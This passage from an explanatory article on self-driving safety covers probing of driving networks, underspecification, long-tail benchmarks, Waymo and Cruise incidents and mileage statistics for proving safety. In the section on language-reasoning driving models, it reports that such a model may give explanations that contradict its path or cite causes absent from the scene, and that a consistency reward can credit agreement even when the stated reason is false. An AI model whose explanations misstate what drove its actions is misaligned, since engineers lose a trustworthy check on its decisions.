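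In another test on 10,000 scenes, the researchers removed other vehicles at random. With no other vehicles left, the policies ran off the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have become easier. They may have been using other cars as a clue to where the road went, much as a cloned policy can use its own previous action as a clue to when to brake. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more scenes.

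The last experiment tested whether predictions about other vehicles actually affect the car's plan. For one nearby vehicle, the researchers changed the features in an early layer:

new features = old features + α × average direction for the chosen future position

The direction comes from the probe's weights, and α sets the strength of the change. In some scenes they moved the vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. A second probe then decoded the car's own plan from a later layer.

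| Network | Scenes tested | Decoded plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 59 | 36 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 58 | 37 (64%) |
| SMART | 64 | 40 (63%) |

Changing only the features of another vehicle often changed the plan, which is good evidence that the networks use their predictions when planning. Correcting wrong predictions often gave a more suitable plan, but this was tested in only 34 of the 181 scenes.

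The experiment doesn't show how many collisions better predictions would prevent, because the researchers measured plans decoded from the network's features, not the outcome of driving with them. In more than a third of the scenes, the decoded plan didn't change. Each grid square is also wide enough to contain three traffic lanes, so a probe could miss the difference between a car in the next lane and one cutting in.

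### Better prediction, slower driving and negotiation

An unprotected left turn, made across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, can involve all of these difficulties at once. If the turn takes six seconds and oncoming cars travel at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the automated car must determine that no vehicle within 84 metres will reach its path before it clears the junction.

Better prediction helps if the car can detect an oncoming vehicle. The vehicle's wheels, speed and position in the lane may show that it is about to turn off, in which case the car does not need to wait for it. Joint prediction helps when the oncoming driver's choice depends on someone else, such as a pedestrian starting to cross in front of the vehicle.

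When an automated car is turning across oncoming traffic, a van waiting to turn the other way can hide the oncoming lane, and the car cannot predict whether a motorcycle is behind the van. It has to edge forward until it can see far enough, slowly enough to stop before it enters the path of a hidden motorcycle. An oncoming driver may slow to let it turn, but the car should complete the turn only once that driver's speed confirms this. Before turning, it also has to settle who goes first with anyone about to cross the side street, because stopping for them halfway through would leave it in the path of oncoming traffic.

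Edging forward slowly makes the start of this manoeuvre safer because it gives the sensors time to detect a hidden motorcycle. But once the car commits to the turn, taking eight seconds instead of six increases the clear distance it needs from 84 to 112 metres. A policy that learns only to be cautious could therefore keep the car in the most dangerous part of the junction for longer.

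## Why behaviour is hard to predict in rare and novel situations

Developers can measure how well a robotaxi handles busy junctions because it crosses so many of them, but they can't do this for situations it has hardly ever met. These situations make up the long tail of driving. Each kind is rare, but together they account for a real share of driving.

### Rare, complex and novel

A situation is rare if it makes up a tiny share of driving. It is complex if the right action depends on many road users, or on how they affect one another. It is novel, or out of distribution, if it is unlike anything in the training data. A situation can be any one of these without being the other two.

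| Situation | Rare | Complex | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mattress lies in an empty lane, and the training data include 300 similar recordings | Yes | No | No |
| The car crosses a crowded junction that the fleet uses every day | No | Yes | No |
| Since the last training run, a city has installed a new type of signal at hundreds of quiet crossings | No | No | Yes |

Whether a situation is novel depends on what a particular network has trained on. The new signal stops being novel once developers retrain the network on recordings of it, but retraining doesn't change how rare the signal is on the road. Rare situations are more likely to be novel because even a large set of recordings may not include them.

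### What "unpredictable" means

A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same sensor readings produce the same path. Engineers can replay a recording and find out exactly what the network does with it. But they can't predict what the car will do from a description such as "flooded road at night".

One description, such as "a flooded road", covers an enormous number of possible inputs. A camera with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels can produce 256^1,000,000 different images, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but those that show a flooded road are still far too many to test. If the car followed a written rule, such as stopping whenever it measures water deeper than ten centimetres, an engineer could read the rule and know the response to every measured depth, but a network's parameters contain no such readable rule.

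Even a deterministic network is harder to predict than a die in a situation the fleet has met only once. Nobody can predict the next throw of a die, but over many throws a six comes up about one time in six. A situation met only once provides no long-run average to rely on.

### The argument from underspecification

The case for expecting surprises has four premises:

1. Training determines a network's behaviour only in situations close to the training data.
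2. Many different networks fit those data equally well.
3. These networks can behave differently in other situations.
4. Tests rarely include those other situations.

If all four are true, developers can't predict from a good test score how their network will behave in a novel situation. This problem is called underspecification, because the data and the loss don't determine a single policy.

A policy with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the policy decides how hard to brake from two signals, each either 0 or 1:

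braking = a × (vehicle ahead shows brake lights) + b × (gap is closing fast)

Suppose also that in every recording both signals are 1 and the driver brakes fully, or both are 0 and the driver doesn't brake. Any weights a and b that add up to 1 then match the recordings perfectly. Because the two signals are always equal, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

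| Starting weights (a, b) | Trained weights (a, b) | Error on the recordings | Braking for a stationary lorry without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.0, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 90% |

All three policies also score perfectly on any test drawn from the same kind of recording. Only a test with an unlit, stationary vehicle can distinguish them, and developers will include that case only if they have thought of it or the fleet has already encountered it.

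Real driving data are much more varied than this. A large fleet records plenty of unlit lorries, which would rule out the first two policies. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, so separately trained networks often agree even on unfamiliar inputs. The third premise is therefore only that networks can differ, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

The first premise also has a weakness, because nobody has a good measure of what counts as "close". An image of a street at night differs from a daytime image in almost every pixel, yet the right action may be the same. The extended stop arm on a school bus changes very few pixels, but it means the car has to stop.

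### Whether networks can recombine what they know

Driving systems constantly meet new combinations of road users, road layouts and weather, and they usually cope. Thirty kinds of road user, 20 road layouts and 10 kinds of weather make 6,000 combinations. A network that has learned these 60 elements individually may do well in combinations nobody has recorded. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles must have included many such combinations, and its cars still crashed much less often than human drivers.

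A network can handle some new situations by combining responses it learned separately, but this works only when the right response to the whole follows from the responses to the parts. A driver should give cyclists room and slow down in rain, so passing a cyclist in the rain calls for both. But if a police officer raises a hand to stop traffic at a green light, the two signals conflict, and a network trained on them only separately has no example of which one takes priority.

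Developers can add that example once they think of it, but they can't list every combination in which one familiar part overrides another, so even a network that usually handles new combinations well can behave unexpectedly.

### CARNOVEL, an early test of novelty

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested networks in situations they had deliberately kept out of training. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, uses the CARLA driving simulator. Every network learned from the simulator's autopilot in one small town, then had to drive through roundabouts, over hills and around turns at unusual angles, none of which the town contained. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or crashing.

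| Network | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL, a form of behaviour cloning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| LbC, using a camera | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| LbC, given the simulator's exact data on the scene | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| DIM, which rates possible paths | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, several networks, most cautious version | 87% | 88% | 42% |

DIM and the camera version of LbC had succeeded in almost every run of an earlier test in a second town, where the roads resembled those in training. Their success there did not indicate how badly they would do at roundabouts. Poor perception can't be the whole explanation, because LbC did no better at roundabouts when it received exact data instead of camera images.

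Filos and colleagues' method, RIP, also provides evidence for the third premise. It trains several networks on resampled copies of the same demonstrations, and each network scores every candidate path by how likely the autopilot would be to take it. The cautious version of RIP keeps only the lowest score for each path, then chooses the path with the highest remaining score. Suppose two networks score a path straight over the central island at 0.9 and 0.1, and a path around it at 0.6 and 0.5. The car would drive over the island if it used the first network alone, but RIP compares the lowest scores, 0.1 and 0.5, and chooses the path around.

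An optimistic version, which used each path's highest score, succeeded in 6 per cent of roundabout runs, compared with 42 per cent for the cautious one. The choice of score mattered because the networks, although they could all drive in the town where they were trained, gave the same path different scores at roundabouts, which were not in their training data.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small, and training data from a single simulated town lacks almost everything that a commercial fleet records. The scores are also hard to compare with others from the period. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022), which used the same benchmark, reports that results from earlier versions of the simulator are no longer comparable because its graphics and pedestrians changed.

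### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Newer tests use recordings of rare events on real roads. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings, most of them 20 seconds long, chosen because they show rare situations. The paper reports that such situations make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving.

That figure comes from a case study of 6.39 million miles of driving logs. Automatic searches for situations such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and flooded lanes returned 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of these, or roughly 2,070 miles, which is one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. The figure combines all the categories, so each kind of situation is rarer still.

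The searches relied mostly on Waymo's automatic labels for objects, their movements and their predicted paths, so they may have missed events in which the labelling software failed to detect the important object. Those events could be some of the hardest cases.

The dataset tests performance in rare situations more than in novel ones, because half of the recordings are for training and cover the same categories as the test recordings. Some cities, however, appear only in the test recordings.

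Xu and colleagues also introduced a new score, because a planned path can be good without matching what the recorded car did. At the critical moment of each recording, trained raters grade three possible paths from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A network's path receives the grade of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Outside that tolerance, the grade shrinks:

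score = rater's grade × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At normal city speeds, the permitted sideways distance after three seconds is one metre. If the path is 1.2 metres off, a grade of 10 falls to 6.3. The program uses the best result from the three rated paths, averages it over the positions at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

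The six submitted systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored from 7.54, for a small network that outputs a path directly, to 7.99, for Poutine, a language model that writes out its reasoning first. Raters treated 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. The baseline, Google's Gemini Flash model, which Waymo fine-tuned only on the dataset's 2,037 training recordings, scored just below the small network.

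The baseline's result supports the recombination objection, because a general-purpose model needed very little driving data to come close to specialised systems. But the test is open-loop, and its scoring is lenient. Five seconds ahead, a path can be 1.8 metres to the side of a rated path, or 7.2 metres ahead of or behind it, and still receive the full grade. A network that turns right when all three rated paths turn left still scores 4.

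### Whether a small displacement is a safe one

The most common open-loop measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the recorded one. It doesn't account for the direction of the deviation, so a plan that passes a cyclist one metre closer than the recorded driver did has the same error as one that passes one metre farther away.

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset to see whether each planned path added a danger that the expert driver's path had avoided. Human annotators compared the two paths, AI agents then sorted the possible dangers into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the results.

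| Planner | Average displacement error over five seconds | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine had the smallest displacement error but added the most threats, while RAP had the largest error and added the fewest. Even among the tenth of plans with the highest Waymo rater scores, 40 per cent added a threat.

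The annotators had instructions to mark every plausible danger, and the most common problem was poor driving quality, so the 65 per cent figure doesn't mean that Poutine would crash in most rare situations. Sun and colleagues also left out scenes in which the expert kept a constant speed, which are probably easier. Poutine's code was not public, so they tested their own reconstruction of it, and VMA is their own planner. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project. These three agreed with one another in 79 per cent of cases, and the other two were less consistent.

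Poutine added threats in 65 per cent of the scenes and RAP in 51 per cent. Both did so in 73 per cent of the scenes where at least one did, compared with the roughly 40 per cent expected if they had failed at random. Because the two planners have very different designs, much of the difficulty seems to lie in the scenes themselves, which complicates the argument from underspecification. Developers may therefore be able to predict which scenes will be hard, even if they can't predict what a given network will do in them.

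### Driving models that reason in language

A driving model that writes out its reasoning might cope better with new situations, because it can draw on general knowledge from text and images. The written reasoning might also let engineers check a decision before the car acts on it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of the most developed examples. A vision-language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation of what the car should do, such as slow down because a cyclist is entering the lane. A second network uses the images and this text to generate the car's path for the next six seconds.

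NVIDIA reports that in closed-loop simulation the model left the road 35 per cent less often than a version without reasoning, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. In its open-loop tests, reasoning helped more in difficult scenes. With the route supplied, it reduced the average error over six seconds from 0.99 to 0.87 metres in those scenes, and from 0.83 to 0.79 metres in a more general test. These errors count only the best of six predicted paths, but a real car has to choose one. They also measure displacement, which Sun and colleagues found to be an unreliable measure of safety.

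NVIDIA reports that the whole process takes 99 milliseconds, fast enough to control a car in real time, unlike Waymo's vision-language model.

The text is useful to engineers only if it corresponds to what the car does. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model trained only on examples may give an explanation that contradicts its path, or mention a cause that isn't in the scene. It therefore added reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward:

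- A large language model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.
- A program translates the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the action in the text. The model gets 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't.
- A third score penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

According to NVIDIA, this training improved the agreement between text and action by 37 per cent. That figure doesn't show how often they still disagree, and agreement doesn't prove that the explanation is true. If the text mentions slowing for a cyclist and the planned path slows the car, the model is rewarded for agreement even if the network was responding to a shadow. The language model's grade gives some protection against invented causes, but it measures how closely the explanation matches the reference, not what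 caused the path.

Researchers could test whether a model's explanation affects its driving by editing the explanation while leaving the images unchanged. If the text changed from "continue" to "stop for the cyclist" and the path stayed the same, the explanation would have little influence on the driving. Jeon and colleagues similarly changed a network's internal features and checked whether its plan changed.

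Reasoning doesn't remove underspecification, because the explanation is also the output of a trained network. Poutine, which also generates reasoning in language, had the highest rater score of the six systems but the most added threats in Sun's tests. The reasoning may not have caused those threats, because the planners differ in many other ways. A developer would still need to test such a model in rare situations as thoroughly as any other.

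### Four incidents and the Waymo flood recall

Incidents on public roads can show whether real systems surprise their developers. A failure may come from perception (the car's estimate of its surroundings was wrong), judgement (it made a poor choice from that estimate) or operations (the service rules and remote staff around it failed). The companies in the four incidents below haven't disclosed enough to show whether a learned network or a hand-written rule made the critical decision, so the incidents are evidence of surprising behaviour but can't confirm that underspecification caused it.

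On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept driving. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles because it might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

The car detected the hazard, so the main failure appears to be one of judgement. It may also have underestimated the depth, which would be a perception error, but Waymo doesn't give the car's depth estimate.

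Operations also played a part, because nothing had kept the car away from the flooded road. Waymo first responded, on the same day, by restricting service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development.

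The situation was rare but hardly novel to Waymo, whose long-tail dataset had listed flooded roads as a search category the year before. Slowing without stopping could equally be a learned compromise between drivers who stop at water and drivers who continue through it, or the result of a hand-written rule for puddles. Waymo left the cause field on the form blank.

### The Cruise dragging

The Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a much less familiar sequence of events. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

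In its recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The first failure after the impact was therefore in perception, because the car didn't recognise that a person was underneath it. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, since it clears the lane for other traffic, but in this case it dragged the person along the road.

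Engineers could plan separately for a pedestrian in the road, a collision and a move to the kerb, but the combination made pulling over, normally a safe response, dangerous. It is unclear from Cruise's recall notice whether the software that classified the impact was learned, hand-written or a mixture. If the decision to pull over was programmed, as it may well have been, the incident shows that written rules can also fail in situations their authors didn't imagine.

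### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and in December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

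Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

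The cars could detect the buses, so this was a failure of prediction and judgement. It also closely fits the recombination problem. Stopping for a school bus and getting out of a bus's way are both correct, but the system gave priority to the wrong one. School buses are common, and the feature had caused no such trouble before. But the software was new, and Waymo's tests before the release hadn't exposed the problem. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour, but no collisions.

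Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was learned or whether the priority feature was a hand-written rule. A learned predictor feeding a fixed rule would fit the description, but so would other designs.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. When it announced the recall in December, it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding, this time for a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five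 other vehicles.

The immediate failure in January was operational, because the car asked a person for help and the person gave the wrong answer. The car may have asked because its perception was uncertain. It behaved much like the cars in the autumn, but the NTSB describes a different cause, and a software update for the autumn problem wouldn't have prevented the January failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, which also reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That reply is consistent with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter.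 NHTSA has not yet established what caused them, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many resulted from the original fault, from remote staff or from something else.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. A single dark traffic light is rare but familiar, and Waymo had designed its cars to treat one as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo claims in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

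During a major power failure, Waymo's cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes cars that froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended service and told its cars to pull over.

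Remote staff can suddenly fall behind when many cars request help. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and 1,000 cars each meet a dark traffic signal every five minutes, or 200 signals a minute in total. If the cars request help at 15 per cent of the signals, staff receive 30 requests a minute and no lasting backlog forms. At 30 per cent, they receive 60, and the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. Each car is behaving as designed, so a test with one car and one dark signal wouldn't reveal the problem.

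The failure was mainly operational. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car independently. Waymo hasn't disclosed what triggers a request for help, including whether a learned confidence score does. It also hasn't disclosed how many requests went unanswered or for how long.

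Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it also removes some human checks. The Austin incident shows that those checks can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often they prevent a mistake.

*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to require some form of proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, leave rubble in the road and disable the mobile network at the same time. Without the network, the cars could not ask remote staff for help.

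## How much driving it would take to cover rare situations

A fleet may drive for years without encountering an earthquake, and many smaller surprises are almost as rare. Driving more miles covers more of these situations, but the number of miles needed depends on whether they are for training a policy or proving that it is safe. A policy can learn from recordings of human drivers, but to prove that it is safe, the policy itself has to drive in situations it didn't train on, for long enough that a dangerous policy would probably have had a serious crash.

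### What a coverage figure measures

Coverage is the share of situations met on the road that the training or test data represent. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as the degree to which a dataset includes every condition, behaviour and hazard possible in the operational design domain. Under either definition, developers must divide driving into types before they can calculate a percentage. The table below uses invented data to show one set of a million recorded events divided in three ways.

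| How developers divide the events | Possible types | Types in the recordings | Share of types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| By kind of road user | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| By road user, road layout and weather | 6,000 | 5,100 | 85% |
| The same, with 10 speeds and 100 positions | 6,000,000 | 420,000 | 7% |

Ideally, each type would contain only situations that the policy handles in the same way, but developers can't know in advance which situations those are. For example, a cyclist's dark jacket may have no effect on the policy at noon but a large effect at dusk.

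Measured coverage also depends on whether developers count types of event or individual events. In the second row, the recordings lack 900 types, or 15 per cent. If those types make up only a thousandth of all events on the road, the recordings still cover 99.9 per cent of events.

Yildiz and colleagues start from a list of 95 types of conflict from a large US study of human drivers, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. Their experiments use 68 of these and leave out cars that run off the road on their own. The list mainly describes how vehicles move relative to each other, so a turn across traffic counts as the same type at noon and in fog. Distinguishing five kinds of weather and two light levels would turn the 68 types into 680, and a dataset with examples of all 68 might lack many of the 680.

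### Estimating how much is still unseen

Developers can estimate how often a car will meet an unseen type without knowing how many types exist. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of events

This works because we can remove any one event from the recordings and treat it as the next one. Its type is then new only if it appeared exactly once in the recordings. If 2,000 types appear once in a million events, this is true of 2,000 of the million events, or 0.2 per cent. A car that meets one notable event every ten miles will then meet an unseen type about every 5,000 miles.

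The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones. An estimate based on data recorded only in Phoenix will be far too low for a snowy city. It also assumes that events are independent. If 40 cars record the same burst water main, that type of event is counted 40 times and looks familiar, although the fleet has encountered only one.

Networks often cope with new combinations of familiar things, so an unseen type of event is not necessarily dangerous. If the policy handled 95 per cent of unseen types correctly, novelty would cause it to fail in only 0.01 per cent of events.

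### The cost of a long tail

How quickly the unseen share falls as data accumulate depends on how common the rare types are. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common type is proportional to 1/k². All the types beyond rank K then have a combined share roughly proportional to 1/K, so to cut the unseen share tenfold, the fleet must meet types ten times as far down the ranking. Those types are 100 times as rare, so meeting them takes about 100 times as much data.

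If frequency falls more slowly, as 1/k^1.5, the combined share beyond rank K is proportional to 1/√K. The fleet then has to reach 100 times as far down, where types are 100^1.5, or 1,000, times as rare. In general, if frequency falls as 1/k^a, with a greater than 1, the data must grow by a factor of

10^(a ÷ (a − 1))

| Frequency of the k-th type | How much further down the ranking | How much more data |
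|---|---|---|
| 1/k³ | 3 times | 32 times |
| 1/k² | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1/k^1.5 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/k^1.2 | 100,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

If a car encounters one event every ten miles, the million events in the earlier example would take 10 million miles of driving. Reducing the unseen share from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent would take a billion miles if frequency falls as 1/k², and 10 billion if it falls as 1/k^1.5.

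Developers can estimate the exponent by repeating the Good-Turing calculation as their data grow. For example, if the unseen share halves with each tenfold increase in data, reducing it to a tenth takes about 2,100 times as much data. This assumes that situation types too rare to have appeared yet follow the same pattern, which nobody can check until they appear. The exponent also depends on how developers define the types.

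The calculation counts a type of situation as covered once the fleet encounters it, although a network may need many examples. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles and the network needs 100 examples, the fleet must drive about a billion miles to collect them. These estimates also assume that the fleet encounters rare events by chance instead of looking for them.

### Elon Musk's 10 billion miles

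In January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the post, but the quoted part doesn't include a calculation. According to Electrek, Musk had earlier indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough.

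Tesla's customers drive enough to reach such totals. They covered about 6 million miles with the supervised version of Full Self-Driving in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025 (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles*, 2026). The cumulative total passed 10 billion miles in 2026. In October, however, Tesla's target for offering unsupervised driving in customers' cars was the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026).

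The delay doesn't show that Musk's figure was wrong, because he wrote about training data, while Tesla's counter measures all miles driven with the software on and doesn't show how many were used for training. The long-tail calculation supports his general point that learning to handle rare situations takes enormous amounts of data, but it gives no reason to expect a threshold at 10 billion miles or anywhere else. If frequency falls as 1/k^1.5, going from 6 to 10 billion miles reduces the unseen share by only about 16 per cent.

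### The rule of three

To prove safety by driving, developers need to know how long a fleet must go without a failure before its record rules out a high failure rate. If the chance of a failure in any mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−p × n)

By convention, statisticians reject a failure rate if it would have produced such a good record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting exp(−p × n) to 0.05 gives p × n = ln(20), which is almost exactly 3. The fleet therefore needs

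n = 3 ÷ p

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US policy institute RAND, applies this calculation, known as the rule of three, to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

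The test is also very hard to pass, even for a safe fleet.

| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |

If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate similar to the human one to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths to occur. A fleet that was 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that it was safer. Musk's figure of 10 billion miles is close to these totals, but it concerns learning rather than proof of safety.

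The proof also applies only to the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove. Suppose fog makes up 1 per cent of driving. A fleet that drives 275 million miles has driven only 2.75 million in fog, and it would need 27.5 billion miles of ordinary driving to collect 275 million foggy ones. This assumes the fleet's death rate in fog is compared with the human average for all conditions. If people were twice as likely to die per mile in fog, proving that the fleet matches them there would take half as many miles.

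In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) objects that Kalra and Paddock don't mention similar work in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier. In the same discussion, Koopman (2025) calls their paper dated and says that later researchers have explored the limits of such calculations. Neither objection changes the arithmetic. However, miles driven before a software update are weaker evidence about the car afterwards, because the update can change how the car behaves. This limit is particularly important for learned policies.

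### What current fleets have driven

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 almost match RAND's figure, but they don't prove the same thing. RAND's test allows no deaths, while Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles also go back to 2019, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, so they cover many software versions. They come from city streets in a few mostly warm places, while RAND's human death rate covers the whole country.

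| Fleet | Miles | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | None in the car |
| Tesla robotaxis, to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | None in the car |
| Tesla robotaxis, all miles claimed by December 2026 | More than 10 million | Unclear |
| Tesla customers using Full Self-Driving | More than 10 billion | Driver |

The figure of nearly 2 million comes from Tesla's quarterly report, as summarised in Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026). Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that Tesla didn't say whether the larger total includes supervised driving.

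The 10 billion supervised miles can't replace driverless miles in this calculation, because the human drivers may have prevented some deaths. Developers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done alone, but the proof then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need well over a century to drive 27.5 billion miles. The pace will probably rise, but even a much larger fleet would not encounter some dangers that matter to a whole country. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), so they meet a situation that occurs once in a billion miles about 3,000 times a year. Waymo's fleet would have had a 24 per cent chance of meeting it at least once in 271 million miles.

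### Using less serious crashes as evidence

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the human rates at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could show that its rates are no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. Showing a 20 per cent improvement takes about 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, and Waymo has driven more than both distances.

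Using these figures to judge the risk of death assumes that deaths fall in proportion to injuries. Human drivers have roughly one death for every 70 reported injuries. If a driverless fleet had 82 per cent fewer injuries but one death for every ten injuries, it would have about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers. This could happen if a policy avoided nearly all ordinary collisions but occasionally drove at full speed into something it hadn't recognised.

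Waymo's published results suggest the opposite, because its serious crashes fell by more than its injury crashes. The assumption is therefore reasonable for Waymo's cars on the streets where they operate. The results are much weaker evidence for fog or snow, where there have been few crashes of any kind to compare.

### Accelerated testing

Dangerous events are so rare that almost all recorded driving contains no information about them, and they can differ in so many details that a few examples cover little of the possible variation. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, researchers in automated vehicle testing, call this problem the "curse of rarity".

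They and their colleagues propose making dangerous events more common in a test and then correcting for it. Suppose human drivers cut in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and developers make simulated drivers do so in one of ten. Each crash after a cut-in then counts for

real frequency ÷ test frequency = 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001 of a crash

If a simulation makes cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent as they are in real traffic, each crash after a cut-in is weighted by 0.001 to estimate the real crash rate. If the policy crashes 50 times in 10,000 simulated encounters, all after cut-ins, its estimated crash rate in real traffic is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or five per million encounters. With cut-ins at their natural frequency, it would take about 10 million encounters to record 50 crashes, 1,000 times as many as in the simulation.

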